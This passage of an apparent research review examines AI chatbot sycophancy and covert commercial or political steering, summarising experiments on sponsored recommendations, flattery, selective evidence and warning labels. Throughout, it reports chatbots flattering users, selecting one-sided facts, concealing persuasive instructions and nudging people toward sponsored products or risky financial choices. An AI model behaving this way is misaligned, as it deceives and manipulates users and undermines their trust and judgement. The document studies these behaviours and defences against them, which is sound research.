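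The interval also understates the uncertainty. The researchers ran the unlabelled condition from 19 to 26 January 2026 and the labelled one from 9 to 11 February, as parts of two separate studies. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two, so differences in who signed up could have hidden part of the labels' effect or exaggerated it. The comparison with the subtle chatbot has the same problem, though such differences are much less likely to explain a gap of 20 points.

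Only 39.9% of the people who were warned and saw the labels said they had noticed bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's arguments. For example, a reader might know that a novel was sponsored and still believe the chatbot's claim that the novel suited her perfectly. The wording of the question may also have lowered the figure, since someone who has read an honest label may not call the recommendation biased. The chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

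### What people did when they learned the truth

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

Before this debriefing, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because those who had only gone along with it would have taken the money. The result counts against the idea that persuaded people secretly didn't want their books. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so not many people can have been very attached to their choice.

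The debriefing lowered the share who kept the book from 37.6% to 32.4% in the group with the persuading chatbot. Twenty-six people switched from the book to the dollar, and five switched the other way. About 152 people had kept the book at first, so roughly one in six of them gave it up after learning how the chatbot had steered them. Keeping the book was not necessarily a mistake, since the sponsored books were as good as the others and the chatbot may have introduced somebody to a novel they would enjoy.

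Nearly as many people changed their minds in the group with labels, where the share fell by 5.0 points. They had known in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books, so they evidently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation, a stronger word than "Sponsored". The researchers also invited people to reconsider immediately afterwards, and some may have switched because they thought the researchers expected it.

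In the search group, the share fell by only 1.2 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built up in conversation may be unusually fragile once people learn of a commercial motive. The comparison between the persuading chatbot and the search engine partly supports this. However, the share fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and the difference between that and the search engine could be due to chance, so people may have resented the persuasion more than the conversation.

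### Advertisements that look like articles

People had trouble recognising paid content long before chatbots. Native advertising is paid content that looks like the editorial material around it, such as a sponsored article on a newspaper's website. As with paid steering in a chatbot, readers cannot rely on a banner or a flashing box to identify it.

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 17 of 242 people (7%) identified a labelled article as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to do so when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used phrases such as "brand voice" or "presented by". In the second, 17% identified the advertisement. The researchers tracked people's eyes and found that 40% looked at a label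 at the top of the page, 90% at one in the middle and 60% at one at the bottom.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, got a similar result from 800 American adults. Most of them read an article about mobile banking with a label showing that it was sponsored, and 9% of these readers recognised it as advertising. The label's design made a difference, though never a large one in absolute terms:

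| Feature of the label | Share who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the named sponsor | 12.0% |
| Small grey text | 5.5% |
| Large text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Without the bank's logo | 6.6% |
| With the bank's logo | 10.5% |

The difference the logo made could be due to chance. Younger readers and those with more education were more likely to recognise the advertisement, even after the researchers accounted for the label's design.

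These figures don't show that people are more alert with chatbots, where 22.3% noticed bias, because the studies measured recognition differently. Salvi and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about bias, and anyone could say yes. Amazeen and Wojdynski first asked whether the page had carried any advertising, then counted only people who could explain that the article itself was the advertisement. This test is stricter, and the researchers admit that it may have missed readers who thought the question was about banners. It also comes closer to testing whether people infer a motive, because readers had to connect the text with somebody who had paid for it.

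Readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who did not (d of about 0.4). Amazeen and Wojdynski could not assign people to recognise it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But those who recognised it felt warmer towards journalism in general, so they were not simply more cynical about the media. They seem to have distrusted specifically the publisher that had passed off an advertisement as an article. Chatbot companies have a similar reason to worry about their reputation if users discover paid steering, and also a reason to make it hard to discover.

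The position of a label or an advertisement probably also matters in a chatbot's reply. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reviews research on advertisements in such replies and notes that earlier studies did not show how people perceive the same advertisement in different places, or how a disclosure changes their perception.

### What brings the money to mind

A product name may alert users to a commercial motive, but mainly when they have not asked for a product. Almost all of Shi and colleagues' participants objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with things to buy. In the bookshop experiment, every recommendation named a product because people had come for one, so the names did not help them recognise a commercial motive.

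Users may not suspect a commercial motive even when a chatbot mentions a product they didn't ask about. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, a chatbot worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Participants generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as advertisements, and 49% noticed no advertisements even when the replies included a disclosure. Without a disclosure, people rated the replies with advertisements as more credible and helpful than ordinary ones. They may have taken the mentions as simple helpfulness, as people usually do when a friend recommends a brand of running shoe.

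Naming the payer is a more direct cue because it shows users the motive as well as the product. This probably explains why "Paid advertisement from Bank of America" worked better than "Partner content", which doesn't mention payment. The cue is still weak if users don't look at it or don't connect it with what the chatbot tells them. It also doesn't show what the chatbot's maker, as opposed to the advertiser, might gain from flattery.

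People can also become suspicious when an answer gets in the way of what they want. Some of the Reddit users complained about compliments because they had to read through them to reach the answer, and Shi and colleagues' participants reacted similarly to padding. Steering readers towards a good novel doesn't inconvenience them, which may be one reason why so few noticed it. A chatbot that steered people towards an overpriced fridge might be easier to catch, at least for those who knew what fridges cost. But users who notice that something is wrong may not connect it to the company's income. They may, for example, blame a long-winded answer on bad design.

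No experiment here varied all three cues, so any ranking is partly a guess. A clearly named payer seems to reveal a commercial motive best, followed by an unrequested product. A conflict with the user's goal seems to help people notice a problem more than it helps them explain it. Ordinary sycophancy usually involves none of these cues, since it promotes no product, no advertiser pays for it, and it tends to give users the answer they were hoping for. The Reddit users who blamed OpenAI's business for it had to find their evidence outside their own conversations, in the instructions posted online and in what they already knew about social media.

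## Why flattery can work on people who see through it

A user who realises that a chatbot is flattering her, and that its maker gains from pleasing her, could discount its praise by the odds formula. The flattery would then barely change her opinion of her work. But according to Fortune (2026), Dan Jurafsky, who worked on the study of quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, says that sycophancy affects people even when they recognise it. That study did not measure who had recognised it, so two older experiments, in which the praise was plainly insincere, provide better evidence.

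### A compliment from a department store

For *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave 55 students a leaflet from a fictional department store that praised them for being stylish and chic. Its writer could not have known how the students dressed, and the store obviously wanted their business. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where both researchers worked, they measured the students' instant reactions to the store (implicit attitudes) and their considered opinions of it (explicit attitudes).

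On reflection, the students allowed for the sales motive and thought less of the store, but their instant reactions stayed more favourable. When the researchers asked again three days later about the store and about plans to shop there, the instant reactions influenced the answers more than the considered opinions did. The instant reactions also held up better when the store was attacked, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*.

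The students only intended to visit an invented store, which is quite different from spending money in a real one. They may also have liked the store more without believing the compliment that they were chic. Still, they had seen through the flattery, as persuasion knowledge is supposed to help people do, and it influenced them anyway. Perhaps after three days they remembered the pleasant leaflet better than their reasons for distrusting it.

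Chan and Sengupta told HKUST (2010) that flattery works because people have "a basic desire to believe in good things about themselves". If so, people who already feel good about themselves should need the compliment less. The researchers tested this with self-affirmation, in which people first think about something they value in themselves. It made the instant reaction less favourable and so reduced the gap between the two attitudes. (The paper's abstract, on the website of the American Marketing Association, presents this as evidence of how the process works.)

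### Praise from a computer that had not judged the work

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave one of three kinds of feedback. Some participants received praise that they believed reflected their work. Others received praise after the researchers had told them that it had nothing to do with their work, and the rest received neutral comments.

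People who knew that the praise was meaningless still felt better than those who received neutral comments. They also thought they had performed better, and they rated the computer and the interaction more highly. Their responses resembled those of people who believed the praise, but with only about 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between these two groups.

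Eun-Ju Lee of Seoul National University extended the experiment in 2008 with a trivia game in which players knew the computer might give them wrong answers. Flattery again improved their opinion of the computer, but only among women, and only when the computer communicated through text and a cartoon character rather than synthetic speech. But flattery also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions.

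### Liking the flatterer and liking oneself

One explanation for these results is that people automatically like whoever compliments them, and still do after correcting their considered opinion. The leaflet experiment, which found the two attitudes side by side, supports this. But automatic liking can't easily explain why Fogg and Nass's participants gave higher ratings on a questionnaire, where they had time to correct themselves. They may have seen no need to, or the praise may have put them in a good mood without their realising it was the cause.

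The wish to think well of oneself explains why people would leave a compliment uncorrected, and the self-affirmation result supports this explanation. Experiments with modern chatbots by Rathje and colleagues also support it. People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot about subjects such as gun control rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, so the chatbot's agreement about politics apparently improved their opinion of themselves.

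Neither explanation means that a user will act on the flattery. A writer might enjoy hearing from a chatbot that her story is moving, know that it says so to everyone, and still send the story to a strict friend before entering a competition. Flattery misleads her about the story only if it affects her judgement as well as her mood. Praise often comes with reasons and examples, which can sway her judgement.

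### One-sided evidence

A user who ignores a chatbot's compliments can still be misled, because she can't easily supply the facts it left out. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could happen even to a person with no vanity. Their imaginary user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, receives a piece of evidence, and updates her odds by Bayes' theorem. This works if the chatbot draws its evidence from the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws evidence that would be typical if her hypothesis were true, and she counts it as independent confirmation.

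Suppose a user is trying to guess a rule for sets of three numbers and thinks two rules equally likely, "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". There are 1,000 possible sets of even numbers, of which 50 go up by two. She suggests the narrower rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. That set has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up under the narrower rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broader one, so seeing it multiplies her odds on the narrower rule by 20 and raises her confidence in it from 50% to 95%. A second such set raises it above 99%. But the chatbot would have shown her sets like these whatever the real rule was.

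Batista and Griffiths prove that if many such users start with the same beliefs, and each suggests a hypothesis with a probability proportional to how strongly they believe it, their average belief does not change. In the example, it stays at 50%. The group therefore learns nothing, even though individual users become more certain, some of them of the wrong rule.

The researchers then tried a version of this task on 557 people. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sets, and they guessed again after each. The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

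| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Sets chosen by the model without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Most still failed to find it, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least learned that they had been wrong. Users of the default chatbot became slightly more confident, though hardly any found the rule.

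In another group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to show, and 11.8% found the rule. Open praise therefore did no detectable extra harm. Rathje and colleagues separated validation from selective information more directly. In their third experiment, as PsyPost describes it, some chatbots gave facts on one side of a political issue while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. So users who watch for compliments are guarding against validation, which misleads less than one-sided facts.

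The number game is weak evidence about people who see through flattery, because Batista and Griffiths did not ask whether participants suspected the chatbot. It also took a median of only 5.4 minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the rule. Of the people who saw random sets, 16.1% dropped out before the final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sets, which may have removed some people who were confused. Even if every missing participant had failed, the random group would still have done better than the default group.

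### Knowing about the bias without knowing its size

Batista and Griffiths's imaginary user trusts the chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. They mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Torres, an accountant, believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to believe what the chatbots told them.

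Chandra and colleagues simulated both the user and the chatbot in conversations about a question with one true and one false answer, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50% sure of each answer. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her current belief in it, and the chatbot looks at two facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer. The researchers called it a catastrophe when the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

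An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, so it mentions a misleading fact 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot never lies but always picks the fact that suits the user. If she has just stated the false answer, it can find a fact to support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Each time it presents such a fact, a user who thinks the chatbot impartial multiplies her odds on the false answer by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and this happens often enough to move her away from the truth.

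Suppose instead that she knows the chatbot always does this. The chatbot could support the false answer 84% of the time if that answer were correct (1 − 0.4²), and 64% of the time if it were not (1 − 0.6²). A supporting fact should therefore multiply her odds on the false answer by only about 1.3 (0.84/0.64). A contrary fact should multiply her odds on the true answer by 2.25 (0.36/0.16), because the chatbot mentions one only when it has no supporting fact to give.

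This correction depends on how often the chatbot is sycophantic, which the informed user in the simulation does not know. She starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and tries to learn both the rate and the answer from the same conversation. That is difficult because the chatbot may keep agreeing with her because it is sycophantic or because she is right.

Informed users ended in catastrophe much less often than trusting ones. But when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to detect and the risk fell. When the chatbot could select facts but not invent them, the added risk was significant once at least 20% of the replies were sycophantic, and informed users fared worse than with a chatbot that also made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is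 harder to detect than invention.

The risk to the informed user is nevertheless small. It follows from Bayes' theorem that a person who starts at 50% and updates correctly can become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that a very small risk matters when a billion people are exposed to it. But if people who know about sycophancy go badly wrong much more often than this, imperfect reasoning must account for most of the failures. The simulation shows that knowing about the bias cannot give complete protection, and leaves open how much it gives ordinary people. (Experiments with warning labels test that more directly.)

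### Wanting the validation anyway

Some people recognise the flattery and choose it. In *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) reported an experiment in which 438 people each discussed one of their own relationship problems with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked a validating chatbot more than a challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed replies. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart lean towards the view that people's wish for validation has shaped chatbots, rather than that chatbots have made people mentally lazy.

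People may feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they may write at length because they are defending themselves. Each participant also used only one chatbot, so nobody knowingly chose a more pleasant conversation over a more instructive one. Ibrahim and colleagues did let people try all three styles before choosing. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who preferred the sycophantic one to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. Many of the others seem to have wanted something other than objective advice.

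Accepting flattery that one recognises can be a sensible choice. In *I had nobody to turn to*, some LGBTQ+ participants disliked chatbots for "pandering" or acting as a "yes man", but others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people. One transgender participant said that looking for affirming material elsewhere could be slow and disheartening, and that some of what turned up within the LGBTQ community was transphobic. A person in this position may know that the chatbot is flattering them and come to little harm. Flattery becomes risky when the same person asks whether to leave a job or a partner and gets affirmation instead of advice.

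People's taste for validation also has limits. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had people judge replies with five degrees of validation. As validation increased, trust and perceived competence rose and then fell. One woman told TechRadar that she stopped believing her chatbot when she pasted in a conversation and it accidentally took her boss's side. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Some of what looks like a taste for flattery may therefore be a reasonable preference for agreement when the user is right.

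### Slanted advice that moved people away from their first idea

The main evidence against this pessimism comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They recruited 1,510 American adults and used 30 decisions from earlier economics research, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and how much income tax somebody owes. Each participant faced ten of these decisions. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

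Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together after talking to a chatbot. They asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the two sides to move further apart, which is what should happen if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides' choices, in standard deviations |
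|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| Chatbot with instructions to be more sycophantic | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by every measure the researchers used, including flattery, but it reduced the gap between the two sides by about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.15 to 0.28 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the point estimates, the two sides converged in 25 of the 30 decisions. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, where there was a right answer.

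Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. In an average conversation, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and some of these were probably new to the user. The researchers also describe a model in which people correctly discount the sycophancy they expect, but a chatbot more sycophantic than they were used to would still mislead them. This fits the third row of the table, where extra sycophancy cancelled nearly all of the convergence.

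Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this last difference could be due to chance. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots as of September 2026. All of them gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but nearly three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so that chatbot was not unusually frank.

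These results show that a sycophantic adviser does not always leave people more attached to their first idea than they would have been without advice. Sycophancy could still do harm, because a person can gain from slanted advice but gain less than they would from honest advice. The results seem to conflict with the number game largely because the studies made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared the default chatbot with unbiased evidence and had no group that worked without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a critical one.

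The decisions also differed from those that cause most concern. Participants had only just formed their leanings, usually about a few dollars or an invented company, and had little pride at stake. A man who has talked for months about buying a food truck has more to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann mention politics and personal conflict as areas where validation may matter more than information. Their experiment did not measure people's opinions of themselves, so it does not contradict the results on self-image. But participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, which suggests that extra flattery doesn't always make people like a chatbot more.

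The researchers also did not ask participants whether they had noticed any sycophancy, so the idea that people discounted it is an inference. The best support for it is that people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. The frequent users may have learned from experience how much a chatbot's agreement is worth, or they may just be better at getting useful information out of one.

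## Whether disclosures and warnings protect users

People who don't notice a chatbot's flattery might still resist it if someone tells them about it. A disclosure can cover what a system is ("you are talking to an AI"), how it tends to behave ("this chatbot often agrees with people who are wrong") or what it is meant to achieve ("this chatbot earns a commission on dishwashers"). A shopper who knows about the commission has a reason to compare prices, but knowing that she is talking to an AI helps her very little. Experiments from 2026 have tested such statements on people talking to chatbots, and advertising researchers have tested similar ones for much longer.

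### Labels on sponsored content

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, combined 57 sets of data on labels for paid content, such as product placements on television and sponsored blog posts. They expressed each effect as a correlation (r) between the presence of a label and people's responses. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to Cohen's d like this:

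d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

| Response to the label | Correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Opinion of the brand | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 | −0.05 |

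Labels had a medium effect on whether people recognised advertising, a small effect on what they thought of the brand, and no significant effect on what they intended to do. The last estimate comes from 19 data sets, so it doesn't simply reflect a lack of data. But the results varied more than chance would explain, so some labels may well have changed people's intentions.

Eisend and colleagues also found that recognising from a label that an article was advertising helped people remember the brand but hardly affected their opinion of it. Understanding that the article was trying to persuade them lowered their opinion. This analysis rests on correlations between people's answers, so some may have suspected persuasion because they already disliked the brand. Labels that mentioned an intent to persuade were better at making people understand it (a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for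 other labels), though few studies had tried them.

Labels that appeared after the content damaged opinions of the brand much more than labels that appeared earlier (−0.35 compared with −0.05). People who find out late may feel deceived, or they may correct an opinion more thoroughly once they have formed it. The comparison is mostly between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. If the pattern holds for chatbots, a notice at the top of the window appears too early to have much effect.

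A disclosure also can't work if nobody sees it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (2016) and found that awareness of disclosures was rather low, but that people who were aware of one did draw on their knowledge of persuasion. To make this more likely, they recommend showing a disclosure for at least three seconds and explaining any logo in words. People may still need a prompt to think about persuasion. In *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020), sponsorship labels aroused more distrust when the researchers had first given people a message to activate what they knew about it.

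### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Unlike a labelled advertisement, an adviser can respond to a disclosure by changing the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed how much money was in jars of coins, with help from advisers who had a better look at the jars. Some of the advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the researchers disclosed this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more. The guessers partly allowed for the incentive, but not enough, and their guesses got worse.

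In an invented example, an adviser thinks that a jar holds $20. If his listener doesn't know about his bonus, he suggests $24 and she believes him. If she knows, he suggests $28 and she takes off $2 to be safe, which leaves her at $26, further from the truth than if she had not known. He may have exaggerated more because he expected her to discount his advice, or because he felt that a person who has been warned can look after herself.

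A model whose input includes a label may use it as a selling point, as occasionally happened in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study. A company might also treat a label as permission to steer people harder. An experiment that changes only what users see will miss both responses.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that people may feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. Sunita Sah, working with Loewenstein and Cain, found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt awkward about turning him down because refusing would imply that he was dishonest. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Most chatbot users can do both, so they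 should be less exposed to this problem than a patient talking to a surgeon.

In other experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, because many then chose to avoid it. A chatbot company that had to disclose paid recommendations might similarly decide not to sell them, which would benefit users even if they never read the disclosures.

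### A banner about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

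One group saw an ordinary chat window, while the others had a banner above the conversation throughout. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one identified the chatbot as AI and warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest repeated this warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to have "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

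The table gives each banner's effect as Cohen's d, compared with no banner. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | AI only | Sycophancy | Sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 in size | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 in size | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 in size | −0.15 | −0.11 |
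| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI-only banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, find it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. Neither warning had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to apologise or make amends.

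Before collecting data, the researchers set a d of 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large. By this standard, neither the AI-only banner nor the strongest banner meaningfully increased willingness to repair the conflict. The researchers can't rule out a meaningful benefit from either sycophancy warning on people's belief that they were in the right, because the confidence intervals include benefits as large as 0.19 and 0.20.

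Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment gives an idea of how much such a benefit would be worth. There, users of a sycophantic chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right than users of a critical one, and the interval around that gap implies a standard error of about 0.115. If half of the 800 participants used each chatbot, the standard deviation must have been roughly:

0.115 / √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 1.6 points

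The gap of 1.03 points therefore corresponds to a d of about 0.64. By its best estimate of 0.09, the strongest banner would undo about a seventh of that, and at the optimistic end of its interval just under a third. (The two experiments had different participants, so this is only a rough guide.)

The paper's title also draws too sharp a contrast between perceptions and influence. The strongest banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only one of these results is statistically significant, but the estimates are almost the same. The contrast is more convincing for willingness to repair the conflict, where the strongest banner's estimated effect is practically zero.

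The warnings did not detectably change how much people felt understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through these feelings, which would fit Chan and Sengupta's earlier finding that a flattering leaflet still influences people after they have discounted it. Participants may also have believed the warning but assumed it applied to other people.

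The word "may" could be part of the problem. This chatbot took everyone's side, so its agreement was no evidence that a user was right. But a user warned that it "may" wrongly agree with her could reasonably assume that it usually doesn't. She would then be much like the informed user that Chandra and colleagues simulated, who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to guess how often.

Every participant used a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a warning also makes people doubt justified reassurance. To find out, researchers would have to display the same banners above an honest chatbot.

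### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Disclosing the chatbot's aim had a much clearer effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The software randomly assigned each person one of 60 policies. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to mention its purpose.

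One group received no disclosure. A second group saw a card with an official European badge for AI-generated content before the conversation, and a banner repeated the message throughout. A third group saw a card with the same badge and the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". That card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and explained that the chatbot had been told not to admit any of this. Participants could not dismiss either card for the first ten seconds.

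| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. After allowing for people's initial opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction, which is better evidence of no effect than the banner study provides. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Among participants who saw no label, 98% knew this, and almost 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

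Adding the aim and instructions cut the shift by about half. With the same allowance for initial opinions, the shift was 6.8 points smaller than with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who knew the aim reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads. They also argued back more often, with 15.5% writing something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They were not detectably angrier, and they did not cut the conversation short. This looks more like weighing arguments than reactance, although the questions about anger and arguing came after people had restated their opinions.

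Whether this counts as protection depends on what people resisted. An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's factual claims as accurate, so the disclosure made people less responsive to a one-sided but largely accurate case. That may be sensible, since a campaign picks the facts that suit it, but anyone who ignored a good argument because of the disclosure lost the benefit of that argument. The disclosure also revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal both, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced the chatbot's influence.

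A warning does not necessarily need much detail to help people resist persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short general warning before a political conversation. It explained that language models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present one side of an issue. Warnings of this kind reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots did not move people very far even without a warning.

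In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this had no detectable benefit, perhaps because the chatbot's first reply usually makes that clear. The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI in general. The banner study found almost the reverse, in that trust in the chatbot fell but its influence hardly changed, though that study measured trust in one chatbot rather than in AI as a whole.

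Smith and colleagues disclosed manipulation while it was happening. They had 488 people ask for everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging somebody who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, half the participants received a notice that it could be manipulative. Small tags then appeared under suspect replies, and clicking on a reply highlighted the suspect phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. People with this interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than people without it.

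The interface's tags relied on information that ordinary users could not get. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model agreed with human judges hardly more often than expected by chance, and the two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% therefore reflects what people can do with reliable information about manipulation, which nobody can yet produce from the chatbot's text alone.

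All these experiments involved a single conversation in which the chatbot tried to persuade the user from the start. Everyday influence may be weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary purposes. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants after one openly persuasive conversation. When a chatbot must wait for the right topic, it has less influence for a warning to prevent. But sycophancy doesn't depend on the topic, so a chatbot can flatter someone in every conversation.

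### Why some warnings worked better than others

The two results are closer than "cut by half" and "no reliable effect" suggest. Disclosing the campaign chatbot's aim reduced its influence by 0.25 standard deviations, and the strongest sycophancy banner reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. The difference is 0.16, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.30 when the uncertainty in the two studies is combined. The comparison is crude because the studies measured different kinds of outcomes, but it suggests that disclosing the aim worked better, by an amount that could be trivial or substantial.

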